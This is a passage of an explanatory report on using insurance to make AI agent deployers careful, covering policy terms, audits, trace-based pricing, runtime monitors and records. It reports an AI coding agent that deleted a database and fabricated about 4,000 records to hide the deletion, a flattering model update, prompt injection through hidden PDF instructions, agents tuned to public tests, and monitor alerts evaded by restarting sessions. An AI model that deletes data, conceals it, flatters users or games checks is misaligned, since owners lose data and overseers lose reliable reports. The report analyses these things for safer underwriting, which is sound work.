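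The private insurers achieved this by basing premiums on a tank's age and construction. One of them charged $185 a year to insure a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost $2,600 to $3,000 more to buy but saved its owner over $5,300 in premiums over its life, in present value. The state fund had offered no such saving. Owners responded to the private insurers' premiums by closing or replacing old tanks sooner.

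Car insurers can now observe how carefully people drive. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large American insurer that invited new customers to plug a device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, speed, harsh braking and night driving, and drivers with good scores got a discount on later premiums. Using data on more than a million drivers, they found that those who accepted the device had 23% fewer claims during monitoring than afterwards, or about 30% fewer after adjusting for days when it was unplugged. But only 10 to 20% of new customers completed the monitoring, and the people who accept it may be the ones most able to change how they drive.

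| Study | What the cover was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Dehejia | No insurance | More traffic deaths |
| Chen and colleagues | No pollution insurance policy | Less effort on water treatment |
| Cassidy and colleagues | No insurance mandate | Fewer violations overall, but more among insured firms than uninsured ones |
| Yin and colleagues | State cover at a flat fee | Over 20% fewer leaks |
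| Jin and Vasserman | Ordinary car insurance | About 30% fewer claims during monitoring |

The tank and monitoring results both compare good cover with crude cover, so neither shows that insurance is safer than no insurance. A gas station without cover might have replaced its tanks even sooner, or it might have gone bankrupt and left the leak in the ground. Of the five, only the Shenzhen mandate reduced harm relative to having no insurance, so it comes close to a net regulatory effect. That reduction may have come more from the prospect of a premium based on past violations than from the cover itself.

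It also helped the tank insurers that a tank's age and construction are easy to verify, hardly change from year to year, and largely determine whether it leaks. An insurer of invoice agents would need something comparable. The list of accounts an agent may pay is a plausible candidate, since it is a recorded setting that someone can inspect. It is much harder to verify whether a clerk really phones suppliers.

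### Separating moral hazard from adverse selection

Jin and Vasserman could compare drivers' claims during and after monitoring because the device came off after a few months. While it was running, drivers who accepted it filed an average of 0.014 fewer claims per six-month policy than similar drivers who did not. Part of that gap arose because safe drivers were more willing to accept the device. To find out how much, they followed the same drivers after monitoring ended and compared the change in their claims with the change among unmonitored drivers over the same period. The monitored drivers' claims rose by 0.009. Selection cannot explain that rise, because the drivers were the same people. Behaviour therefore accounts for 0.009 of the 0.014, or 64%, and selection for the rest.

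Yin and colleagues, who had no device to remove, relied on two facts about the state funds. The funds were so cheap that practically every owner used them, careful or not, and every owner in Michigan later lost that option at once. Owners therefore didn't choose between the two kinds of cover based on what they privately knew about their own tanks.

The researchers also considered whether privately insured gas station owners were hiding more leaks. They thought this unlikely, because the federal penalty for not reporting a suspected leak was $11,000 a day and anyone buying a station would test the soil. A wholesaler can hide a diverted payment far more easily, but once insured it has a reason to disclose the loss, because it must report the loss to claim for it. Recorded incidents could therefore rise after deployers buy cover even if their care has not changed, and a researcher who overlooked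 this would wrongly attribute the rise to moral hazard.

An AI insurer could fairly test whether a rule reduces losses by applying it as each policy comes up for renewal. Suppose it requires every invoice agent to have a fixed list of approved accounts. Firms that renew in January will face the rule six months before firms that renew in July, and their renewal dates probably have nothing to do with how careful they are. If losses fall in the January group and then, six months later, in the July group, the rule is the likely cause. Comparing customers who already keep such a list with customers who don't would be much less convincing, because firms that keep one probably take other sensible precautions too.

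### How cyber insurers came to leave security to their customers

Cyber insurance dates from the mid to late 1990s. Some of the first insurers commissioned expensive security assessments before agreeing to cover a firm. Customers resented the long, intrusive process, and the insurers could not show that it improved their results, so most of them soon stopped requiring assessments.

American officials still hoped that insurers would raise standards by offering better-protected firms more cover or a lower premium, much as the tank insurers had done. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought insurers, companies and security specialists together to discuss how a larger insurance market might help.

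Insurers mostly sent out questionnaires instead. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes long forms in which companies report their own security, but which often miss how a safeguard works in practice. For example, a firm may truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even though it is turned off for the one account an intruder needs. Since the answers were a poor guide to risk, insurers set most premiums by revenue or industry, which is close to a flat premium in the invoice model.

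Competition made it hard for any single insurer to do better. An insurer can demand a precaution only if it offers a discount worth more than the precaution costs. Otherwise the customer's broker will find an insurer that doesn't require it. In the invoice case, moving from basic to strong care costs the wholesaler $80,000 a year and saves a full insurer $100,000 in expected claims. A $90,000 discount would benefit both, but only if the insurer can confirm for less than $10,000 that the clerk is making the calls. If confirmation costs more than $20,000, no discount can benefit both.

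Cyber insurers found it more profitable to limit the damage after an attack. Many victims handled breaches badly, overpaying for help or adding to their legal liability. Insurers therefore assembled panels of approved lawyers, investigators and recovery firms, negotiated bulk prices, and put customers in touch with them immediately. In 2016 the Lansing Board of Water and Light, a utility in Michigan, paid a ransom of $25,000, but response and recovery brought the total cost to $2.4 million. In such cases, an insurer could save far more by speeding up recovery than by resisting the ransom demand.

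Customers wanted the same thing. Companies buy insurance so that they can carry on with their business, and a security rule that disrupts their work defeats that purpose. Fast, expert recovery makes each incident cheaper and is probably the most useful thing cyber insurers have done. But it left security decisions to the customer, and paying ransoms promptly encouraged further attacks.

Ransomware then made this approach much more expensive. Insurers had not anticipated the jump in claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled premiums for many customers. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the preceding years as a race to the bottom. New insurers had entered the market, prices had fallen, cover had broadened, and even insurers that wanted customers to improve their security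 could not compel them. Once cover became scarce, insurers could set conditions, and leading ones began to require multi-factor authentication. Firms also began to test their backups and keep them offline so that they could restore their files without paying a ransom.

Some underwriters did not expect much from the new rule. Many customers could comply by switching on a feature in software they already owned, and insurers suspected that the requirement would lapse once competition returned. So far, that seems not to have happened. Trout's reply to Schwarcz and Wolff reports that premiums have fallen back to roughly their earlier level, but that insurers agree on requiring both multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, software that watches individual machines for signs of intrusion.

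It is much less clear which of the required controls reduce claims. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers often lack good evidence on this, even for common requirements such as encryption and firewalls. Insurers' claims files should be the best source, but they don't always record which safeguards were in place when an attack succeeded, partly because the lawyers who oversee investigations don't want that written down. Universal requirements make the problem worse, because if every customer has multi-factor authentication, for example, the insurer has no customers without it for comparison.

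### Whether AI insurers will do better

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the disappointing record of cyber insurers, except on risks such as crashes of autonomous cars, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to learn from. They argue that insurers will struggle to find out even how often things go wrong with most agents and generative systems, because companies rarely have to report AI incidents and the victim of an attack may never know that the attacker used AI. Few insurers employ people who can audit a complex AI system, and brokers and clients will press them to keep the process undemanding. Even a skilled auditor would have few standards to apply, because experts agree on little beyond general ideas such as testing and transparency.

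Schwarcz and Wolff also worry about losses that strike many customers at once. Thousands of deployers may rely on the same few models, so one flaw could produce claims from all of them. Cyber insurers face a similar danger, and they have limited how much risk they take on and kept deductibles high. If AI insurers do the same, they will have less reason to invest in their customers' safety. But, as in the invoice model, such limited cover also does little to make a deployer careless. This risk is therefore a reason to doubt that insurance will bring either large benefits or large harms.

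They conclude that insurers will help customers reduce their legal liability without reducing the risk. They would rather have governments collect the data, and they approve of California's September 2025 law requiring large AI companies to report on risks and safeguards. They argue that reporting rules for cyber incidents could have started twenty years earlier if regulators had not assumed that private companies, led by insurers, would gather the information.

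Trout replies that every new risk lacks a loss history, so the lack of one does not by itself show that insurers will fail. AI systems are also unusually easy to test. An insurer could send a wholesaler's agent a thousand forged invoices and count how many it pays, whereas nobody can cheaply stage an accident at a nuclear plant. The insurer would learn far more from the invoice test than from a questionnaire, but it still would not know how often real thieves will try or what tricks they will use next year.

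Trout adds that the description of cyber insurance is out of date. Insurers no longer rely only on annual forms. They now also scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and get information from the large cloud providers. This is a strong answer to the complaint that insurers cannot see what they are insuring, but a weaker one to the claim that they have done little for security, since an insurer can learn a great deal about its customers without making them safer.

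Trout's other evidence is that cyber insurance makes money. In 2017 two worldwide attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion, yet claims across the American cyber market that year came to 32.4% of premiums, below the 40% to 60% that insurers typically aim for. Trout attributes the bad results of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly secured systems. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation if, as Schwarcz and Wolff report, the surge in ransomware claims had already begun in 2019.

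Profit shows only that an insurer's total premiums were enough to cover its claims and expenses. An insurer could achieve that while charging careful and careless firms the same, but it is the price charged to each deployer that gives it a reason to take care. Trout acknowledges that the profit figures show little about how accurately insurers price individual customers.

MacColl and colleagues offer evidence against the most pessimistic view. They concluded that the ransomware losses had led insurers to require stricter security, and that insurance was one of the few market mechanisms giving organisations a reason to improve their security. They also wrote that the effect on the number and severity of attacks "remains to be seen," and that too few organisations buy cyber insurance for it to replace regulation. Overall, the evidence supports Schwarcz and Wolff's account of cyber insurance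 up to about 2019. Evidence from the years since shows that insurers can raise minimum standards when cover is scarce, but it does not yet show that fewer firms have suffered attacks as a result.

AI insurance could follow either pattern. AIUC already ties its policies to an audit, but early cyber insurers also required assessments at first and dropped them when customers could find cover without one. As more insurers enter the market, they will be able to keep requiring audits only if customers benefit, such as through a lower premium or a certificate that impresses their own clients. More ordinary policies now exclude AI, which helps specialist insurers keep the requirement because deployers have fewer alternatives.

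The likely outcome also differs between the wholesaler's two main risks. Double payments resemble leaking tanks because nobody is trying to cause them. They can be counted, and an insurer with enough customers could learn which settings prevent them, at least until the agent builder replaces the model. Forged invoices resemble ransomware because thieves will change their methods once a precaution becomes common. Trout expects AI risk to involve fewer intelligent adversaries than cyber risk, which seems right for AI as a whole but not for agents that can send money.

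### How many firms a test needs

Even an insurer that recorded everything would need a great many customers to learn which requirements work. Suppose 3% of firms with invoice agents have a serious incident each year, and a new requirement would cut this to 2%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of detecting an effect that isn't there, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The number of firms they need in each group is then roughly

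*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ 0.01²*

or about 3,800. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The middle bracket measures how much the two incident rates vary by chance, and 0.01 is the difference between them. With 3,800 firms in each group, the researchers would expect about 114 incidents in one and 76 in the other. With 380 they would expect about 11 and 8, and luck alone could easily produce that gap.

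| Yearly incident rates to tell apart | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 1% | 280 |
| 3% and 2% | 3,800 |
| 3% and 2.5% | 16,800 |
| 0.3% and 0.2% | 39,000 |

The top row matches the invoice example, in which full cover at a flat premium raised the richest firm's risk from 1% to 5%. Moral hazard on that scale would show up fairly quickly. The third row shows the effect of a requirement that works but that only half the firms follow, as in Shenzhen, which halves the average benefit. The last row is probably closer to the truth for the severe losses that worry insurers most.

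Studies of cars and tanks could reach these numbers easily. Jin and Vasserman had over 750,000 drivers in each period of their main comparison, and Yin and colleagues had records of about 236,000 tanks. An insurer in today's small AI market is unlikely to have 7,600 customers with comparable agents. Following each firm for two years would cut the number needed by roughly half, but in that time the firms might well change the agent's model, permissions and tasks, so the researchers would no longer be studying the same risk.

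Insurers could pool their records if they agreed on what counts as an incident, but they may not want to. Jin and Vasserman estimated that if the car insurer had to share its monitoring data with rivals, it would offer drivers less to take part, and fewer would be monitored. Sharing loss records reveals less to rivals than sharing a method of spotting good customers, so a rule that required insurers to share only incident records should do less to weaken their incentive to collect data.

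Researchers also need far fewer firms if they measure precautions instead of incidents. Suppose half of all wholesalers phone suppliers to confirm new bank details, and an insurer's requirement raises this to 60%. Just under 400 firms in each group would be enough to detect the change. The result would show whether insurance had made firms more careful, but not whether the phone calls prevent thefts.

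## Writing and monitoring a policy for an AI agent

Insurers must set the terms of AI policies long before they have records from thousands of comparable firms. Each term discourages some kind of carelessness, but an agent can make mistakes, or change, in ways that leave the term with little effect. Several papers from 2026 propose more technical ways to set the terms and check that customers follow them.

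### What the policy covers

A policy first has to specify which agent it covers and for what work. Otherwise the wholesaler could insure an agent that pays invoices and then let it grant credit to customers. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes insuring agents only in a defined role, with one type of task, limited permissions and comparable records of past work. The policyholder would disclose how independently the agent acts and how much money it can move. Shifting the agent to riskier work without the insurer's agreement could reduce or void the cover. The paper argues that an unrestricted general-purpose agent is not insurable on its own, because an insurer couldn't tell which past events resemble the agent's next task.

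A narrowly defined role can leave honest customers without cover. If the policy covers "paying invoices" and the agent sends a supplier a refund, the insurer may say that refunds are different work. A broadly defined role lets the agent's duties grow, one small permission at a time, until they no longer resemble the work the insurer assessed.

The policy also has to name the losses it covers, which insurers find awkward. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM that sets out four scenarios: a payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach involving AI, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. The report says that each would involve different policies but does not name them.

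### The loss that stays with the firm

A deductible gives a firm a reason to prevent small losses, while coinsurance makes it pay a share of every dollar lost above the deductible. The difference matters more for agents than for clerks because an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. Suppose the invoice agent overpays 5,000 bills by $900 each, $4.5 million in all, and the policy has a $5,000 deductible. If each overpayment counts as a separate loss, the insurer pays nothing. If they all count as one loss, the wholesaler pays $5,000 and the insurer pays the rest. In that case, the wholesaler has no financial reason to look for the error after the sixth overpayment. With 20% coinsurance, each further overpayment would cost it $180.

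How much an insurer pays can depend on the aggregation clause, which defines when several losses count as one. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest that AI insurance policies should settle such questions in advance, for instance by specifying whether similar errors from one faulty dataset are a single loss.

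Sublimits discourage carelessness about the largest losses of a given kind. Xu and colleagues recommend them for financial work, and in their scenarios a $2,000 deductible with a $500,000 cap cuts the insurer's claims by 53%. But if a sublimit makes the policy pay less for fraud than for software errors, the firm has a reason to describe a fraudulent transfer as a software error.

### Which controls to require

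An insurer can make cover conditional on particular precautions. It could start with the list that cyber insurers already use, which includes multi-factor authentication and software that detects intruders. But Erin Kenneally says that no standard cyber control would have helped in about 92% of recorded AI incidents.

Hinton reports that this figure comes from Kenneally's own coding of 357 publicly reported incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026, drawn from sources such as the AI Incident Database. For each incident, Kenneally asked whether a standard control, if already in place, could plausibly have interrupted or materially reduced the harm. The answer was no for 329 incidents, or 92%. Existing controls would have partly helped in the other 28 but would not have fully prevented any of them.

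The count can't show how effective cyber controls are, because an attack that they stop never becomes an incident in a public database. It also weights trivial and ruinous errors equally, and it relies on the judgement of Kenneally, who has a commercial interest in the answer. The count does not come from Kenneally's earlier academic paper, *Artificial Insurance* (2026), in which Kenneally compares policies and controls across 15 categories of AI risk and argues more generally that they fit AI badly.

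The figure does support the narrower claim that a password check can confirm who is using a system, but not that an authorised agent has made the right decision. The risk-modelling company CyberCube likewise points out that AI can cause harm while working exactly as designed, with no attacker involved. Ordinary security still matters against intruders, who increasingly reach AI systems. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy Without Control*, IBM found in 2026 that 21% of breached organisations reported a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13%. The wholesaler therefore needs ordinary controls to protect its mailbox and bank login, and different ones to stop its agent from paying a forged invoice.

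Insurers have started asking about those other controls. In *Security Leaders Say AI Innovation Comes First. Insurers Are Asking Questions* (Hinton, 2026), a consultant at the security firm Tevora says insurers now want to see inventories of AI systems and rules for their use. But a customer's confidence in its own controls is poor evidence, so an underwriter can't base a discount on it. *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders by the security company RSA. Of those who were extremely confident that they could find every agent in their organisation, 49% reported an incident involving one, compared with 17% of the least confident. Perhaps firms that had suffered an incident then improved their controls and became more confident, or perhaps confident firms look harder and find more incidents.

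### Standards, audits and tests

Trout and colleagues want insurers to rely on outside standards and auditors instead. They compare four standards:

| Standard | Issuer | How often it changes | Offers a certificate | Sets minimum test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | Probably every five years | Yes | No |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, the American government's standards agency | Every few years | No | No |
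| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Unknown | Yes | No |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Quarterly | Yes | Yes |

The standards vary widely in how specific they are. On invented answers, for example, ISO 42001 only requires organisations to define and document how they verify their systems. AIUC-1 prescribes filters that check an answer against its sources, and a product must pass outside tests for certification. On this comparison, AIUC-1 looks the most useful for underwriting AI agents, but AIUC also sells insurance that depends on the standard. Four of the paper's listed authors work at AIUC, although the paper's disclosure mentions three. Other authors work for insurers and brokers that could profit from a larger market, or for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose customers want cover. The co-authors from outside AIUC take no position on whether its standard is better than the others.

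Under the plan, an auditor would inspect the wholesaler's safeguards and procedures once a year and repeat the technical tests about every quarter. A firm that failed would have time to fix the problem before a second round. If it failed again, it would pay more or lose its cover at renewal. This would discourage a firm from buying a safeguard for the inspection and then neglecting it, although the firm could still switch the safeguard off between tests.

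Passing a test is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the agent pays none of 1,000 forged invoices, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, if thieves send 100 forgeries a year, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is 26%. To show that this chance is no more than 1%, the agent would have to reject about 30,000 test forgeries without an error, all as convincing as the ones thieves send.

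The agent builder may also tune its product to the test. If the test invoices are public, the agent can learn to reject those and still pay other forged ones. An insurer can keep some test invoices secret and replace them often. Controls that look good but do little are harder to deal with. A wholesaler could impress an auditor by requiring a human to approve every payment, even if the clerk clicks "approve" 400 times a day without reading. Trout and colleagues suggest asking how often staff override the agent. The auditor could also slip a few forged invoices into the clerk's queue.

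Other controls change what the agent can do. Trout and colleagues mention a "rule of two", under which an agent may have only two of three abilities: reading untrusted content, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. An invoice agent needs all three, so the wholesaler would have to split the work. One agent could read each invoice and pass on only the supplier's name, the amount and the order number. A second agent, which never sees the document, would pay the account already on file. This wouldn't prevent a double payment, but it would be much harder for hidden instructions in a PDF to reach the agent that controls the money.

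### Keeping staff able to take over

Human approval protects the wholesaler only while its staff can still do the work. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports that in a survey by the professional association ISACA, 64% of security teams had never rehearsed an AI incident and only 8% rehearsed regularly. A policy could require such rehearsals. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) describes mathematically when insurance would encourage a firm to keep its staff in practice.

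Bauer considers a professional firm whose clients can no longer judge its skill from its work, because the AI writes as fluently as an expert. A bookkeeping firm that runs invoice agents for other companies would be one example. The firm promises to pay damages if its staff miss an AI error. This promise costs less if the staff catch most errors, so clients can infer from a large promise that the firm has kept its skills. But the firm can promise only what it can pay, so it needs an insurer to promise more.

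Suppose the firm keeps a share *r* of the promised damages, and the insurer charges a markup *m* over expected claims on the rest. Let *q* be the chance that the insurer's audit reveals how skilled the staff are. For every dollar of expected damages that skilled staff prevent, the firm itself saves

*r + (1 + m)(1 − r)q*

If the firm keeps a sixth of the damages and the markup is 20%, it saves 17 cents for each dollar it cuts from expected damages when the insurer never learns of the reduction, 67 cents when audits detect it half the time, and $1.17 when they always detect it. The last figure exceeds a dollar because lower expected damages also reduce the markup the firm pays.

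For the same reason, clients can learn only so much from a firm's insurance. In Bauer's model, one promise can separate skilled from unskilled firms only within a certain range of contract sizes. The width of that range depends on the firm's own capital plus *(1 + m)q* times the insurer's capacity. For a firm with $2 million of its own and $10 million from the insurer, this sum is $2 million without audits, $8 million if audits succeed half the time, and $14 million if they always succeed. Extra cover from an insurer that doesn't audit can move the range towards larger contracts but can't widen it. Audits may eventually make the promise redundant as a signal, without harming clients, because clients who learn the results no longer need it.

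An insurer could assess employees' skill by inspecting training logs, rosters and drills in which employees handle exceptions. For an invoice team, the drill might be a day's work without the agent. The main weakness is that a firm can keep one well-practised clerk for the inspector to meet. Bauer's results come from equations and invented scenarios, so they can't show how quickly bookkeepers lose their skills. Bauer cites a medical study in which experienced endoscopists became worse at finding precancerous growths after routine exposure to AI. Bauer is affiliated with Aegis Compliance and Strategies, an Estonian company. If it sells compliance services, as its name suggests, it could gain from a rule that made insurers audit staff.

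### Premium credits and mistaken checks

An insurer can charge less to firms that take precautions too expensive to require of everyone. Trout and colleagues say that cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40%. A 25% discount on the $200,000 premium for basic care would save the wholesaler only $50,000, less than the extra $80,000 that strong care costs, so it wouldn't pay for strong care. A 40% discount would save it $80,000, just enough to cover the extra cost.

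A discount also tempts firms to claim precautions that they don't take. The break-even premiums for full cover are $500,000 with no care, $200,000 with basic care and $100,000 with strong care. Suppose the insurer's check always passes firms that take strong care but sometimes passes others by mistake:

| What the firm really does | Spending on care | Premium if caught | Premium if passed as strong | Posing as strong pays if the check passes more than |
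|---|---|---|---|---|
| No care | $0 | $500,000 | $100,000 | 55% of such firms |
| Basic care | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | 20% of such firms |

Strong care costs a firm $280,000 in total. If the check passes a share *e* of firms that take no care, such a firm expects to pay $500,000 − $400,000*e*, which is less than $280,000 when *e* exceeds 55%. A firm with basic care expects to pay $300,000 − $100,000*e*, which is less than $280,000 when *e* exceeds 20%.

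The insurer can therefore miss half the firms that take no care and still make carelessness unprofitable. However, it has to catch at least 80% of the firms that keep a list of approved accounts but have stopped making the phone calls. These firms look much more like careful ones, so finding their smaller lapse takes a more detailed check. A quick scan of the payment settings would find a missing list, but an inspector might have to compare phone records with changes of bank details to find the missing calls.

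The problem gets worse if the check fails firms that do take strong care. If it wrongly fails 10% of them and charges them the basic premium, strong care costs $290,000 on average. A basic-care firm then spends less by posing as strong than by taking strong care if the check passes more than 10% of such firms. A stricter check that catches more cheats may therefore achieve little if it also fails many honest customers. A penalty can compensate for a weak check. If the check catches only half of the firms that skip the calls, charging each firm it catches an extra $60,000 removes the gain from skipping.

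### From an agent's records to a premium

The check would matter less if an insurer could price the agent's behaviour directly, but specialist insurers have not agreed on how to do this. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* finds that some use adversarial tests and others use governance reviews or litigation models. Trout and colleagues propose multiplying the likely size of a loss by its probability and by how much the firm uses the agent, then adjusting for the system, the industry and the risk of many simultaneous claims. They would estimate the probability from tests until real claims accumulate.

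Xu and colleagues start instead from the trace, the record of what an agent did on a task. Their method, trace-economic underwriting, sorts each action into a class such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting. Fixed rules then score the action on how widely it could do damage, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it happened and how clearly a log would link a loss to it. The method multiplies the weighted total of these scores by a score for irreversibility. Reading a file scores 0 for irreversibility, so it adds no risk. A completed payment scores 0.90, and a permanent deletion scores 1.

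The method gives 60% weight to the average action and 40% to the most dangerous ones, and converts the result into a probability of loss, *p*. The expected claim is then

*p · v · (1 − c) · E[min(max(S − D, 0), L)]*

Here *v* measures how well the record supports a claim, and *c* is the customer's coinsurance share. *S* is the size of the loss, *D* is the deductible and *L* is the policy limit. *E* is the average over possible losses. The premium is the expected claim plus a margin, plus a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

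In the paper's worked example, an agent repairs some code and then runs a change on a live customer database. Eight of its ten actions are harmless, but the database change is risky because the agent did not test it first. The estimated chance of loss is 22.1% and the amount at stake is $29,200, for an expected loss of $6,453. Adding a 5% margin, 30% of the worst-case average of $18,327, and $50 for administration brings the premium for this one task to $12,324.

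Small choices also change the example's result considerably. The example counts only the worst action as dangerous, although the general formula averages the worst fifth, which here means two actions. Averaging both lowers the chance of loss to about 13% and the expected loss to roughly $3,800.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks for four kinds of customer. A flat price for all customers differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for the trace-based price. The flat price also overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, which would lead to adverse selection. The simulation generated each trace from the same hidden failure rate that determined the loss, so the trace was bound to be informative.

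Real traces were less informative. The researchers applied the score to 5,000 runs from SWE-smith, a public collection of coding-agent work. Given one failed and one successful run, the score ranks the failed run as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network reached 68% but would be harder to explain to a customer disputing a bill. The researchers assigned the dollar losses by rule, using public incidents as a guide, rather than taking them from insurance claims. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but that shows only that the rules looked reasonable.

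The method may suit the database example better than the invoice agent. A payment to a thief and a payment to a real supplier are both completed transfers, and their traces may look almost identical. The clerk's phone call won't appear unless someone logs it. An insurer could use traces to charge the wholesaler more for larger or more frequent payments. That would restrain how much the wholesaler uses the agent, but the insurer might still be unable to tell basic care from strong care.

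Accurate pricing alone does not keep an insurer solvent either. In another simulation, premiums with the 30% worst-case charge covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of runs. Raising the charge to 100% increased that share to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover.

### Watching the agent at work

A premium does not reduce losses unless someone acts on it. In a test on 1,000 real coding runs, Xu and colleagues found that trace-based pricing did not reduce the worst losses. Sending every delete, database or financial action for review reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases to $5,018, with reviews in 25.7% of runs. Reviewing only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of review cut that average to $3,069, with reviews in 18.8% of runs.

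The same reasoning shows which invoices a person should review. Suppose a review costs $220, the paper's default for financial work, and always catches fraud. If one in 10,000 ordinary payments is fraudulent, only payments above $2.2 million are worth reviewing. If one in 100 payments is fraudulent when the bank details have just changed, the threshold for those payments falls to $22,000. An insurer that required a review of every payment would waste the clerk's attention on payments that carry almost no risk.

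Harbor's planned product would combine monitoring with insurance. A company that pays for the losses its monitor misses has a reason to make the monitor work. It also has a reason to interrupt customers too often, because a delayed payment mostly hurts the customer.

Xu and colleagues describe how such a monitor could work, though they are not selling one. It updates the risk score after every action and raises an alert when the estimated chance of loss passes a threshold and the current action is hard to reverse. In the database example, with a threshold of 15%, the monitor stops the agent before it changes the live data. If the calculation averages the worst fifth of actions instead, the estimate stays below 15% and the monitor raises no alert. A customer could also avoid an alert by restarting the agent with a clean score, so the researchers would carry the earlier score over to the new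 session.

Trout and colleagues expect most monitoring to eventually run through model developers and cloud companies, which already hold much of the data. These companies could tell an insurer which model a customer uses, whether its content filters are on and how often its agents move money. Trout and colleagues also argue that active insurers do better, citing the best quarter of large American cyber insurers, whose claims have been well below the market average relative to premiums. But insurers can also lower that ratio by charging more or choosing safer customers, so the figures don't show how much monitoring contributed.

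### When the model or the prompt changes

An invoice agent's behavior can change after it passes testing because the wholesaler may edit its instructions, the builder may connect a new tool, or the developer may replace the model. Xu and colleagues propose that a major model upgrade should trigger a new assessment or a revised premium. Requiring a firm to report changes discourages it from loosening the agent's permissions after an inspection.

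The duty to report changes fails if the firm doesn't know about them. In 2025 OpenAI made one of its models more flattering and withdrew the update about a week later, as Trout and colleagues recount. A business using that model might not have noticed. CSIS adds that insurers often can't see which models their customers run, so they couldn't remind customers to report a change either. A duty to report every edited prompt would overwhelm the insurer with notices, and might lead firms to keep an old model with known weaknesses to avoid the paperwork of changing it.

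A better clause would probably focus on the agent's permissions and test results. The wholesaler could test the agent on a fixed set of forged invoices after every change it knows about, and once a week in case there are changes it doesn't know about. It would notify the insurer only if the agent failed a test or gained a new power, such as adding payees. However, a set of old forgeries won't reveal a weakness that arrived with the new model.

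A faulty model update could also cause the simultaneous claims that worry Schwarcz and Wolff. Three developers supply over 80% of the enterprise market, according to Trout and colleagues. Suppose an insurer charges 1,000 careful wholesalers $100,000 each, collecting $100 million. If one faulty update causes a tenth of them to lose $10 million each, the insurer owes $1 billion. With 10,000 customers, it would collect $1 billion and owe $10 billion. Xu and colleagues prove that when a shared fault can affect every customer, adding customers does not make the average loss predictable.

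Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses that come from failures of the underlying model. A single deployer cannot prevent such a failure, but it can limit the damage by capping payments or keeping a second model ready, and the exclusion gives it a reason to do so. Proving that the model caused a loss is hard. An investigator might have to run the same invoice through the bare model, then examine the builder's instructions and the data the agent looked up. If the developer has retired the model, nobody can run this test.

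### Records and refused claims

To investigate a loss, the insurer needs records of the agent's inputs and outputs, its payments and other actions, its instructions at the time, and any human approvals. Requiring these records makes it harder for a firm to claim precautions that it never took. The agent should not be able to alter them. According to Trout and colleagues, Replit's coding agent deleted a database and then fabricated about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. Even complete records may not show the cause of a loss if the agent read a malicious web page that has since disappeared.

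Trout and colleagues also propose pooling such records in a shared database of incidents and near misses, with the model, estimated loss, root cause and logs for each. Their best precedent is a project in which American malpractice insurers and anaesthesiologists analysed closed claims and used the findings to develop safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. Anaesthesia deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though medicine improved in other ways over the same years. Agents' failures may be harder to learn from because agents change faster than operating theatres and often produce wrong results that look plausible and go unnoticed.

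As a last resort, an insurer can refuse a claim. Xu and colleagues suggest excluding harm from prompt injection and similar attacks unless the customer followed specified controls on the agent's inputs and its contract leaves the remaining risk with the agent's provider. Read strictly, this requires both conditions. A wholesaler whose provider accepts no liability would then have no cover if instructions hidden in a PDF misled its invoice agent, however careful the wholesaler had been.

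A policy that excluded every incident in which an agent acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content would leave out much of what a deployer has to worry about. In a survey of 501 American IT and security managers, 77% said this had happened in the past year, and 57% had a confirmed case (Hinton, 2026, *AI Agents Are Getting Phished*). IRONSCALES, which commissioned the survey, sells email security, and the survey's definition is broad enough to include minor events.

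A narrower ground for refusing claims could replace some of the advance checks. Suppose the insurer charges $100,000, takes the wholesaler's word that it phones suppliers, and investigates only if there is a theft. A rich firm that takes basic care but skips the calls pays $200,000 a year for care and premium, and has a 2% chance of a $10 million loss. If an investigation would expose the skipped calls more than 40% of the time, the risk of a refused claim makes the calls worth their cost. The same detection rate deters a rich firm from taking no care. Few firms have a theft in any year, so investigating only after thefts would be much cheaper than inspecting every firm.

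The threat of a refused claim doesn't work on the $2 million wholesaler. Even if the insurer always discovered a lack of care, taking no care would cost the firm only $200,000 a year on average, made up of the $100,000 premium and $100,000 for the 5% chance of losing everything it owns. Strong care would cost $280,000, so the firm would take the risk, and after a theft its suppliers would go unpaid. An insurer can rely on refusing claims only when the customer has enough to lose. With poorer firms, it has to check their care before the money is gone.

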